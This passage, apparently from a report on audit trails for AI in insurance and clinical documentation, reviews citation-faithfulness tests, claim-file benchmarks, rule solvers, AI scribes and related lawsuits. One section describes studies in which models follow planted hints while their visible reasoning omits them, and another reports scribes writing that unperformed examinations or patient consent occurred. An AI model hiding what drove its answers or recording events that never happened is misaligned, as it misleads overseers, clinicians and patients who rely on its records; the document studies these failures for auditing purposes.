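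Khan and Bhuyan's main test used passages that the model had not already cited. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved on the three Wikipedia-based datasets, and 3% on a set of web texts. Khan and Bhuyan fault the original study for reporting raw rates without a control, meaning the same test without the planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. If a test counts any citation of such a passage, the rate is 100% even without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the same phrase, which reduces the problem, but their 55% rate is still hard to interpret.

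For passages the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, so the missing control doesn't explain why one study found 57% and the other 15% or less. The studies used different models, phrases and counting rules, and any of these could explain the difference. Neither result is a good estimate for an insurer's own system.

Even with a better control, the test couldn't prove that the model ignored the original source when it wrote the first answer. If the citation moves, that shows only that matching words can attract it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text may change how the model works internally.

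Medical records make this failure more likely, because staff copy phrases from one note to the next. "50 metres unaided" might appear in a treatment goal, a physiotherapist's entry and a discharge letter. A model that cites by matching words could link to any of them, not just the source document. Before launch, an insurer could run Wallat and colleagues' test on old records by planting phrases in irrelevant pages and counting how many citations move to those pages. It should report the result separately for each type of document.

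Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. Counterfactual checks look more promising. In Torres and colleagues' removal test, they raised the share of proper responses from 0.57 to 0.76, although about a quarter still failed.

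Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't judge the source. A claims clerk may be unable to tell whether a long genetics report supports the summary, and then has to trust that the model worked from the report. Wallat and colleagues make a similar point about legal and medical documents. Insurers should give such reports to someone qualified to read them rather than rely on the citation.

### Statements that come from the model's weights

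A model can also write a sentence that isn't in any of the retrieved passages. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting text, but the weights contain no list of documents. Thousands of articles about aspirin in pregnancy may each have slightly changed many of the same weights, so the model's statement about week 12 has no single source document for an auditor to request.

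Researchers can try to trace such a statement to the training data in two main ways. The simpler is to search the training text for the same words. Wallat and colleagues mention QUIP-Score, which measures how much a model's output overlaps with its training text in short sequences of characters or words. A long, unusual match suggests that the model has reproduced a particular text. A common phrase such as "walked 50 metres unaided" could appear in many documents, and even an exact match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from the matching document.

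The other approach estimates how much a training document influenced an answer. The direct test would be to retrain the model without that document and compare the answers. Doing this for every document is far too expensive with a large model, so researchers use mathematical approximations. These can point to influential documents, but they can't reconstruct a chain of steps from one document to one sentence. Both approaches also need access to the training data, which most commercial suppliers keep private.

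Tracing a statement about a patient back to the model's training data would rarely help, even if tracing worked perfectly. The patient's record was presumably never in that data, so a match would describe someone else. If no passage in the record supports a sentence about the patient, the system should delete the sentence or mark it as unsupported.

General medical knowledge, such as facts about aspirin, is different because the model may well get it right. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from its weights should cite itself or give no citation. In a medical report, it would be more useful to find a current guideline that supports the statement and record that someone added the reference afterwards. This gives the reader real evidence without misrepresenting where the statement came from.

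### Whether readers check

These links protect patients only if someone opens them. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of US and Dutch physicians, doctors said that checking an LLM's references reassured them about its quality. One chose the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources. Some also relied on gut feeling or asked the model further questions. Interviews can't establish how often doctors open a reference or whether they would notice that it doesn't support the answer.

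Citations can also increase readers' trust in an answer even when they don't check the sources. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers often treated the presence of a citation as proof. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that checking becomes an extra task for people who already have a convenient answer and may lack the time, language skills or expertise to do it. Even a source that supports the claim may be unsuitable for the reader, for example because the study covered a different group of patients.

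An insurer can check at little cost whether its reviewers open the cited pages and read them properly. Access logs can show how often reviewers open the pages. To test how well they read them, the insurer could take 200 closed cases, change the citations in 20 of them to pages that don't support the sentence, and ask reviewers to assess all 200. If reviewers report only eight of the 20, they are catching 40% of these errors, and the insurer shouldn't describe human review as a reliable safeguard.

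Displaying the quotation beside the sentence, as Zhang and colleagues propose, saves the reader a click. But in most of the failures they found, the quotation looked right and lacked one detail, an omission that a hurried reader could easily miss. The display should also highlight whatever the quotation doesn't cover, which in the rehabilitation summary might be the word "unaided".

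## Conclusions drawn from several documents: trial reports, benefit rules and claim files

No page states that "the patient's walking distance doubled in two weeks". A person or software concluded this by comparing 25 metres in the entry of 17 February with 50 metres in the entry of 3 March. A link to page 212 can't support the conclusion because that page covers only one of the walks. To check it, an auditor needs both entries, the calculation, and some reason to think the two walks were comparable. If the patient walked unaided in February and with a frame in March, the longer distance may hide a decline.

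Insurance decisions often have many more steps, and a correct result doesn't show that each step was correct. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six LLMs on 3,780 synthetic claim files for car, property and health insurance, with about 23 rules to judge per file. GPT-5.6 Sol judged individual rules best, getting 95.5% right, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of files. If errors were independent, this figure would be about 35% (0.955²³). The model still made the correct payout decision in 80% of files. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of files had a correct payout decision but at least one wrong rule judgment.

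The models judged the rules and the payout in separate requests, so the wrong judgments didn't feed into the payout and aren't a record of how a model reached it.

The researchers also changed facts in the files so that an intermediate judgment, such as the cause of the loss, should change. Models that had judged the original file correctly got the changed one wrong 29% to 40% of the time. This matters whenever a clinic corrects a record after the insurer has drawn conclusions from it.

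### PROVE: fixed code checks the numbers in trial reports

A drug company reports a clinical trial in a large set of tables, figures and listings, many of which depend on the same numbers. Companies program important analyses twice and have people read the results, but wrong denominators and subgroup figures still reach documents for FDA advisory committees. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), who work at the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, describe a system called PROVE that looks for such errors in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*.

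PROVE turns each table cell into a record of its value, meaning and location, and links it to related cells. An LLM can help identify a cell's meaning, for example by recognising that two differently worded rows both report tumour response. It can also find relevant passages in the trial protocol or the statistical analysis plan. Ordinary code does all the calculations and comparisons. Users can switch the LLM off if the rules they work under exclude LLMs, as the draft Annex 22 would for critical work in drug factories.

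Suppose one table reports that 63 of 150 patients responded to the drug, or 42.0%, and a related table lists 148 patients in the same group. The code computes 100 × 63/150, confirms the 42.0%, and flags the mismatch between 150 and 148. PROVE reports the check, the expected and observed values, the cells concerned, and any relevant protocol passage. A statistician still has to check the patient data to find out which denominator is right.

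To test the system, Lu and her co-authors generated ten synthetic lung cancer trials and inserted 15 errors into a copy of each trial's report. When the row labels matched the vocabulary in the code, every automated version found every error and raised no false alarms. The table gives the average results after the researchers reworded some labels.

| Method of matching labels | Inserted errors found | Findings that were inserted errors |
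|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 53% | 99% |
| Similar spelling | 59% | 99% |
| Numerical similarity of meaning | 53% | 99% |
| LLM | 99% | 100% |
| Biostatisticians without AI | 47% | 53% |

All the automated versions used the same code for the arithmetic, so the LLM's advantage came entirely from recognising which rows to compare. The LLM missed one error in the ten reports.

The comparison with people is weak because seven biostatisticians each had between 15 minutes and an hour for one report, much less time than a company's usual checks take. PROVE also had rules for the types of errors that were inserted, so the 99% doesn't estimate what share of errors it would find in a real report.

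The exact-wording version missed about half of the errors, probably because it didn't recognise the labels and so never ran the relevant checks. A report without findings looks the same whether the checks passed or never ran. PROVE should therefore list every check it ran and every cell that no check covered. The log should also include the meaning the LLM assigned to each row, because the code will compare the wrong numbers if the LLM mistakes "serious adverse events" for "all adverse events".

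### Rules with nested exceptions

A benefit decision is mostly a logical calculation in which an agency applies eligibility rules, with their exceptions, to an applicant's circumstances. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for SNAP, the largest US food-assistance programme. The system checks an encoded version of California's eligibility rules against the agency's decision, its explanation and the applicant's circumstances. The notice sent to the applicant is often the only public justification for a decision, so such a check could help people without access to the agency's software.

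*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests encoded rules in more detail, using UK citizenship requirements and invented insurance wording rather than benefit law. In the system it describes, an LLM reads the law and writes explicit rules, each with a reference to a clause. Software looks up the reference and stores a direct quotation. A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then applies the rules to a person's details and returns the decision, the conditions the person met or failed, and the quoted clause behind each condition. All three authors work for Aethis, the company that makes the system.

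They also invented a law on spacecraft crews to test nested exceptions. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission (D). An applicant therefore passes this requirement if the following is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but passes under D. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. A solver given this formula can't make that mistake, because D alone makes the formula true.

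The table shows how LLMs did when Simpson and colleagues gave them the full text and the facts and asked for a decision. The insurance test grew from 58 to 74 scenarios between March and April 2026.

| Model | Spacecraft law, March | Spacecraft law, April | Construction insurance, March | Construction insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | No test | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | No test | 74 of 74 |
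| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | No test | 72 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No test | 68 of 68 | No test | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No test | No test | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

In March, all of the models' errors were wrongful refusals. Prompting Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently cut its wrongful refusals on the spacecraft law from seven to four, but added 20 wrongful approvals.

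Most of Opus 4.6's errors had disappeared by April, under the same model name and with the same prompt. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two rounds, so nobody can repeat its results. Simpson and colleagues conclude that a company can't rely on an accuracy figure if the supplier can change the model without notice. Earlier versions of their paper reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 scenarios right at a low reasoning setting. They withdrew this finding because no saved script could reproduce it, and a fully logged rerun got all 11 right.

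LLMs have improved since these tests, so accuracy is becoming a weaker reason to use a solver. Auditability is a better reason, because a stored set of rules gives the same answer next year and an auditor can see which condition failed.

### When the rules themselves are wrong

The solver scored 100% in all of these tests, but it applied the same rules that the researchers had used to define the right answers. No LLM wrote those rules, so the score is little evidence of how well the LLM translates the law.

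Results on LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, are better evidence. The system generated the rules from task descriptions, and an LLM extracted the facts from each case. The system answered 900 of 949 cases correctly, compared with 879 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 871 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when those models were asked directly. On the six tasks that the researchers picked at random, the system's lead over these two models was not statistically significant.

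If the LLM writes "over 60" where the law says "60 or over", the solver refuses every 60-year-old who depends on that exemption and displays the correct clause beside the incorrect rule. The citation is valid, the program runs correctly, and a replay gives the same refusal, but a test case with an applicant aged exactly 60 would expose the error. Simpson and colleagues treat test cases written by legal experts as their main safeguard, but they concede that nobody has independently reviewed the generated rules against authoritative interpretations of the law.

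The facts can also be wrong. The spacecraft and insurance tests supplied them in structured fields, but real files don't. In the rehabilitation case, a solver that received "walks unaided: yes" could apply every coverage rule correctly and still end coverage for a patient who needs a walking frame.

A wrong rule is easier to correct than a series of wrong LLM judgments, because it affects everyone in the same way. An agency that has stored each applicant's facts and the version of the rule it applied can fix the rule, rerun its past cases and find the people it wrongly refused.

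### From 420 claim files to one reserve

Insurers also draw conclusions from many claims at once, for example when they estimate how much money to set aside for future payments. For *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that extracts information for such estimates from workers' compensation files. The Casualty Actuarial Society funded the work.

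The prototype uses an LLM in two stages. In the first, the LLM reads each document separately, such as a doctor's letter or a phone call transcript, and extracts values, each with a confidence score, a source and a written rationale. In the second, the system combines the documents for a claim into variables such as injury severity. The design has 36 of these variables, and the researchers tested 14.

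Two pharmacists compared the results for 20 synthetic claims with the underlying documents. They gave average scores of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5, but their scores differed by at least two points in 38 of 200 assessments. About 60% of these disagreements involved neighbouring categories, such as "moderate" and "major".

The researchers then applied the severity categories to 420 synthetic claims using the chain ladder method, which projects future payments from how earlier claims grew. The estimate of what the insurer still had to pay was 6.5% too high when they treated all claims alike and 4.0% too high when they projected minor, moderate and major claims separately. The improvement came to about $20,000 on claims costing $28 million in total and was not statistically significant.

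The second estimate was $837,063. Of this, $688,157 came from 92 major claims, or about $7,500 each, compared with $85 for each minor claim. An auditor would therefore want to know whether those 92 claims really were major. The prototype's output for each claim identifies the documents behind the severity category, but the total doesn't identify the claims. The link is easy to lose when an actuary copies the categories into a spreadsheet and adds up the results. To trace the total back to a doctor's letter, the insurer would have to keep:

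- the claim numbers in each group, with the category each claim had on the day of the calculation, and any claims the actuary left out;
- the values extracted from each document, with the prompt and model version;
- a list of the documents that the system skipped;
- the settings that determine how much each type of document counts;
- the actuary's calculation and the payment data it used.

The settings are the easiest to overlook. People chose them by hand, and a single edit could move many claims from "major" to "moderate" without any change to the documents or the model.

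### Two records that conflict

These settings also determine what happens when documents conflict. Lieberthal and colleagues give a medical provider's letter a weight of 0.95 and a phone transcript 0.45. The system multiplies the weight by the LLM's confidence, by the relevance of that type of document to the variable, and by a factor that is smaller for older documents.

Suppose the rehabilitation clinic writes to the insurer on 3 March that the patient walks 50 metres unaided. On 5 March the daughter phones to say that the patient has fallen and now needs a frame. Both accounts may be true, but the summary reports only the first. The study's relevance figures for injury severity are 0.90 for a provider's assessment and 0.38 for a phone transcript. With those figures, and confidence scores of 0.90 and 0.75, the calculation before any adjustment for age is:

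Letter: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77

Phone call: 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.38 = 0.13

The letter is two days older than the call, but the call would outrank it only if the letter's age factor were below 0.17. The system discounts the call repeatedly for much the same reason, since phone transcripts get a low weight, a low relevance and usually a lower confidence score. Their confidence scores typically ranged from 0.65 to 0.80, and the prototype's default cut-off is 0.7, so it could filter out some calls before comparing them with other evidence. This ranking is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it works badly for news the clinic hasn't recorded yet. Before a denial, the system should send any later contradiction to a person, whatever its score.

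The summary's citation would pass the usual checks, because the letter exists and supports the sentence. The list of sources used would include the letter and nothing about the call. The list would look the same in each of the following cases.

| What happened to the call | Entries that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The insurer never added the transcript to the claim file | The phone system's list of calls, compared with an inventory of the file |
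| The software skipped the transcript as too short | The list of skipped files, with reasons |
| The LLM read the transcript but missed the frame | The transcript, beside the values extracted from it |
| The system dropped the frame because of low confidence | The dropped value, its score and the cut-off |
| The letter outweighed the call | Both values, their scores and the settings |
| The reviewer deleted the frame from the summary | The original draft and the reviewer's edits |

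Lieberthal and colleagues' system explains how it resolved a conflict, which would cover the fifth case. The others need separate entries, because a list of used sources doesn't show which documents the system didn't use. With only that list, an auditor has to compare it with everything the insurer held when it made the decision to find what is missing.

In a 400-page record, that leaves hundreds of pages, nearly all of them irrelevant. A logged search for evidence against the sentence would give the auditor a much shorter list. But if the clinic never sent the insurer a nurse's note about the frame, the note won't be in the insurer's inventory, so the auditor would have to compare the insurer's file with the clinic's own.

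### Whether written reasoning can serve as the record

Lieberthal and colleagues go too far in describing the rationales, sources and scores as "a complete audit trail of the decision-making process", because the model writes the rationale and may leave out something that influenced the value. The same problem affects the chain of thought, the longer reasoning that many LLMs write before they answer. Some models produce it as separate "thinking" text that users may never see.

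Researchers test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, its reasoning should mention the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Among the kinds of hint, those that suggested staying consistent with an earlier answer were acknowledged least often, at 35.5%. An insurer's prompt could easily contain a similar hint, such as a previous denial or a forecast discharge date.

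A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the thinking text with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

These shares are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in thousands of words of reasoning without any admission that the hint mattered. Some models would also have chosen the wrong answer without the hint. The scoring method matters too, since in another comparison by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

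*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also found that commercial LLMs answering medical questions often gave plausible explanations that only weakly reflected what determined their answers. Physicians rated some models' explanations higher than others', but lay participants found them all about equally good. Patients are therefore in a poor position to judge a fluent explanation of a denial.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the model relied on its stated reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, found that correct answers often depended less on the stated reasoning than incorrect ones did. Perhaps models get easy questions right whatever reasoning they write. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that checking whether an explanation is complete and correct can't establish whether it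 caused the answer. Establishing that requires an experiment, such as the one in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time and observed whether the model's answer changed.

Insurers should keep the thinking text where the supplier provides it. In Young's cases, it contained words related to the hint 88% of the time, compared with 33% for the visible answer, so an insurer that stored only the answers would lose most of the clues. If the text includes "the forecast is 17 days, so coverage should end on day 17", an auditor has a strong lead and can test it by rerunning the request without the forecast. The forecast may still have influenced the answer even if the text doesn't mention it.

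The insurer should keep the model's thinking text separate from the reviewer's own reasons and shouldn't send it to a patient as the explanation for a denial. In the phone call example, thinking text that reads "the daughter reports a frame, but the clinic's letter is more reliable" would show that the model had received the information from the call. The auditor could then ask why nobody at the insurer phoned the clinic.

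## AI-written clinical notes and the recordings behind them

In the rehabilitation case, we have so far assumed that the physiotherapist wrote the 3 March entry and treated it as the source document. Many clinicians now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. If the clinic uses one, a model may have drafted the entry on page 212 from a recording that no longer exists.

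### From a conversation to a signed note

*At some doctors’ offices, AI is listening in the exam room* (Dissent, 2025), a repost of a news story by Sarah Gantz, describes how primary care doctor Bracken Babula uses an AI scribe. Babula closes the door, asks whether the patient minds a recording and presses a button on his phone. Within minutes of the end of the visit, a note divided into sections is on his screen, with the problems discussed and the recommended next steps. Burke (2026) writes in *From Algorithm to Exam Room* that large suppliers of electronic health records increasingly build this function into their own products.

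Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. An LLM then selects what seems medically relevant and rewrites it as a note, which the clinician edits and signs.

Suppose the physiotherapist told the patient on 3 March, "Fifteen metres, well done. Tomorrow we'll try it unaided." The speech software could transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", and the LLM could then merge the two sentences into "walked 50 m unaided". The physiotherapist had ten more patients to see and could sign the note without noticing either error.

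In a 2024 report on the Permanente Medical Group in California, Tierney and colleagues described a case in which a doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination and an AI scribe wrote that the doctor had performed it.

### Links from the note to the transcript

Some products link each sentence of the draft to the part of the conversation it came from. Amazon's documentation for HealthScribe, a service that software companies can build into their own scribes, describes two output files. The transcript file divides the conversation into segments, each with an identifier, a speaker, the words, and start and end times in the audio. The note file gives the identifiers of the segments offered as evidence for each sentence. A program can use the two files to show the matching words or play the matching audio when the clinician clicks on a sentence. Abridge, a large scribe company, sells a similar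 feature called Linked Evidence.

The physiotherapist who clicked "walked 50 m unaided" would see the word "tomorrow" and could correct the note in seconds. As with other citations, the link doesn't prove that the model relied on that segment, but this matters little to someone who was in the room and can judge the words directly.

The links don't reveal omissions, because a sentence missing from the note has no link. If the patient mentioned a fall on Tuesday and the draft left it out, every link could still work. Scribes should also list the segments of the recording that no sentence in the note cites. Much of that list would be small talk, but software could filter it for symptoms, medicines and events before the clinician signs.

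### How often the notes are wrong

Asgari and colleagues (2025), a team that includes staff of the scribe company Tortus, had clinicians check 450 LLM-written notes from 18 experiments with different prompts and methods. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians classed 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that should have been included, and about 17% of these omissions were major.

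These percentages amount to about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions per note. Major omissions averaged about 0.64 per note, more than three times the rate of major unsupported statements (0.19). The averages include experiments with poor prompts, so a finished product may do better, and newer models probably do, but links can't reveal any omissions that remain.

Tierney and colleagues' evaluation was much more favourable. Over ten weeks, 3,442 doctors used a scribe in about 303,000 visits, and reviewers gave 35 sampled notes an average score of 48 out of 50. That sample is too small to measure rare but serious errors. If one note in 50 had such an error, there would be a 49% chance of finding none in the sample (0.98³⁵).

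It is harder to find out how much clinicians correct AI drafts. Duggan and colleagues (2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, whose time in notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment after they began using an AI scribe. The clinicians evidently still did a lot of work on their notes, but the time doesn't show whether they were correcting the draft, adding examination findings or looking something up.

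A hospital could measure doctors' edits by comparing each draft with the signed note. But if a doctor changes nothing, the draft may have been perfect or the doctor may not have read it. The hospital could distinguish the two by checking a random sample of signed notes against the audio before the audio is deleted.

In WISeR, a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, for example, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and human review raised the share to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This rate can't be calculated from the final decisions alone, so hospitals that keep only the signed note can't calculate the equivalent for their AI scribes.

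### Why hospitals delete recordings

Retention depends largely on contracts and settings. A clinic at Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, told one patient that his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month, according to a lawsuit described in KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). HealthScribe puts its output files in the customer's storage, so the customer decides when to delete them.

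Privacy is the best reason to delete the recordings. A note about a therapy session might be half a page, but a recording has everything the patient said, including remarks about relatives who never consented. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI tools to record conversations, and that this worries patients and practitioners. Some patients may not tell a doctor about drug use if they expect the clinic to keep a recording for years.

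Saving storage space is a weak reason not to keep the recordings. A 20-minute visit takes about 5 megabytes at a bit rate suitable for speech, so 100,000 visits would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Their transcripts would take about 2 gigabytes.

Hospitals also want to limit their legal exposure, since a recording could contradict the doctor's note in a malpractice case. *Raphael v. Mantei* began when Gail Renee Raphael asked the Vancouver Clinic for the recording of a telehealth visit in which her doctor withdrew from her care. The American Medical Association (AMA) and two Washington state associations asked the Washington court to treat scribe recordings like dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that all such aids should be protected from disclosure in litigation. On 7 August 2026 the court ruled that state law gave Raphael no right to the recording because it served an "administrative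 purpose", according to Henry in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article published by the AMA itself.

The comparison with dictation is weaker than the associations suggest. A dictation tape contains only the words the doctor has already chosen for the note, whereas a scribe's recording contains both sides of the conversation, and the software makes the first selection. The associations also told the court, correctly, that the recording contains no professional judgment, but that is why a patient who disputes the doctor's judgment would want it. The ruling comes from a trial court interpreting one state's access law, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

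Once the recording and transcript are gone, the signed note is the earliest surviving record unless the hospital saved the draft. Under the ALCOA principles, a drug laboratory would have to keep the first record of a test result, but hospitals have no comparable general duty for conversations.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio for about 90 days, so that patients have time to read their notes and object, and to suspend deletion when someone disputes a note. The hospital could keep the draft and the cited transcript segments for as long as it keeps the note. These excerpts reveal much less than a full recording, because they mostly cover matters already in the note, but an auditor would still need the audio to discover that a transcribed "fifty" was really "fifteen". Patients should be able to refuse the recording, or ask for early deletion, without losing care.

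### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Sharp announced its adoption of Abridge's scribe in April 2025. In its press release, Abridge promised "comprehensive, compliant, and billable documentation" (Abridge, 2025). Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic that July and later read in his notes that he had been told about a recording and had agreed to it. He says neither happened. In late November he filed a proposed class action in San Diego's state court, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review.

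The complaint alleges that Sharp recorded patients secretly, although California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. It also alleges that Abridge's software automatically inserted statements into medical charts that patients "were advised" and "consented". The second allegation matters more for evidence provenance, because a false consent statement would record an event that never took place, in the document a hospital would use to defend itself.

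Saucedo also says that the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording. If so, the main factual dispute is about consent. He seeks damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. According to a news story carried by ArcaMax, the suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and it cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. At one violation per patient, damages for 100,000 patients would total $500 million.

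In a brief public response, Sharp said that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it can't comment on pending litigation. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the court had ruled on any of the allegations.

Saucedo's recording might not settle whether he consented. Babula asks for permission before he starts recording, so his recordings might contain no consent even when the patient gave it. Saucedo's recording would help him if it captured, say, his surprise at learning of the app, but it would prove little if it simply didn't mention consent. If the clinic deleted the recording on the schedule it described, it was gone by about September, before the suit began.

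The software's settings and the note's edit history would be better evidence. If a template added the sentence about consent to every note, the sentence doesn't show that any particular patient agreed. If a clinician typed it or ticked a box after asking, the edit history should show who did so and when. Saucedo's lawyers could compare the sentence across thousands of notes. Identical wording would suggest a template, though the template could still be accurate if staff always asked first.

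Hospitals can avoid this dispute by recording consent as a separate entry, with the name of the person who asked, the time and the patient's answer. The scribe shouldn't start until that entry exists, and it should never write the consent statement.

Several similar suits followed. In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California over their use of Abridge, according to TechTarget. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a class action that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that the hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve Abridge's products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). If that allegation is right, Abridge benefits from the recordings long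 term, while a patient who wants to correct a note may find that the clinic no longer has the recording. The suits also give hospitals a reason to delete recordings sooner, which would protect privacy but leave more notes that nobody can check against a recording.

### What HIPAA requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their vendors to "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information. The rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a hospital could log that the physiotherapist opened the note at 10:05 and signed it at 10:06 without logging what changed.

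The rule also sets no retention period for the logs. It requires organisations to keep required policies and certain other documentation for six years, and many apply the same period to logs as a precaution.

| Record | Specific federal retention period | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | None | Whether the transcript has the right words |
| Transcript | None | Whether the draft matches the conversation |
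| AI draft | None | Whether the model or the clinician introduced an error |
| Signed note | At least five years for hospitals in Medicare; state law may require longer | What the clinician approved |
| Access log | HIPAA requires activity records but sets no express period for them | Who opened, changed or signed the note, and when |

If a hospital treats transcripts or drafts as part of the medical record, it has to keep them for as long as it keeps the note, which is one reason to classify them as temporary.

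HIPAA also gives patients a right to see their records. Providers currently have 30 days to respond, so a recording kept for a month could disappear before the deadline. A final rule announced in November 2026 cuts the limit to 15 days, with one possible 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Providers must comply 240 days after publication, or around mid-July 2027. Faster access will help patients find mistakes in their notes while the audio still exists. It is less clear whether patients can get the audio itself under HIPAA, because the right covers records used to make decisions about them, and hospitals will argue that doctors use only the final note.

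### Marking AI-written notes in FHIR

In FHIR, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") labels a note as AI-written. A Provenance record for the physiotherapist's note could also list the scribe software and its version as the author, the physiotherapist as the verifier, and the transcript as the source.

AuditEvent records would then show what the verification involved. If they cover every action and show the physiotherapist signing but nobody opening the transcript, an auditor knows that the physiotherapist relied on memory. Memory may be enough a minute after the session, but it is much less reliable at the end of a day with 20 patients.

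A label on the whole note doesn't separate the model's sentences from those the physiotherapist typed. The Provenance record still names the transcript as the source after the clinic deletes it, but nobody can open the transcript any more. This information can also be lost when the clinic sends its record to the insurer. If the clinic prints the record to a 400-page PDF, the insurer's software will read the sentence about 50 metres but won't receive the label.

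Federal data requirements don't fill this gap. Version 3 of USCDI, the core set of health data that certified US software exchanges, has only two provenance elements: the author's organisation and a timestamp. Neither shows whether AI drafted a note from the clinic or a physiotherapist typed it.

### Federal certification after the 2026 changes

Hospitals rely on federally certified record software to take part in Medicare's programmes for exchanging data. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer tested it and what its known risks are.

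ONC is removing this requirement, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks, in a rule called HTI-5. Both remain in force until 28 December 2026, when the removal takes effect, and a few other parts of the rule follow on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed to drop 34 of 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule drops 14 and keeps the basic privacy and security requirements (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

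ONC argued for the removal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic accepts that clinicians rarely opened it but argues that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and supervise software. It also reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic has the better argument, because ONC could have dropped the bedside display and still required developers to give buyers the same facts in a document. Hospitals now have to negotiate for those facts in each contract, which will be hardest for small hospitals.

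The old requirement was of limited use for scribes anyway. ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines a predictive tool as one that supports decisions with a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", and leaves developers to judge whether their products qualify. A developer could argue that a scribe only writes down what people said. The guidance also exempted record suppliers from describing tools they did not supply, so a scribe that a hospital bought separately could fall outside the rule. Even with all 31 attributes, an auditor would learn how the developer built the scribe but not which words in the conversation led it to write "unaided".

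The same rule moves certification towards FHIR connections between systems. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants these connections to support more automation and a wider range of data. Insurers' software may therefore receive clinical notes faster and with less human handling. ONC should require the AI label to be sent with the notes, which would cost far less than the source attributes did.

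### When an insurer's AI cites the note

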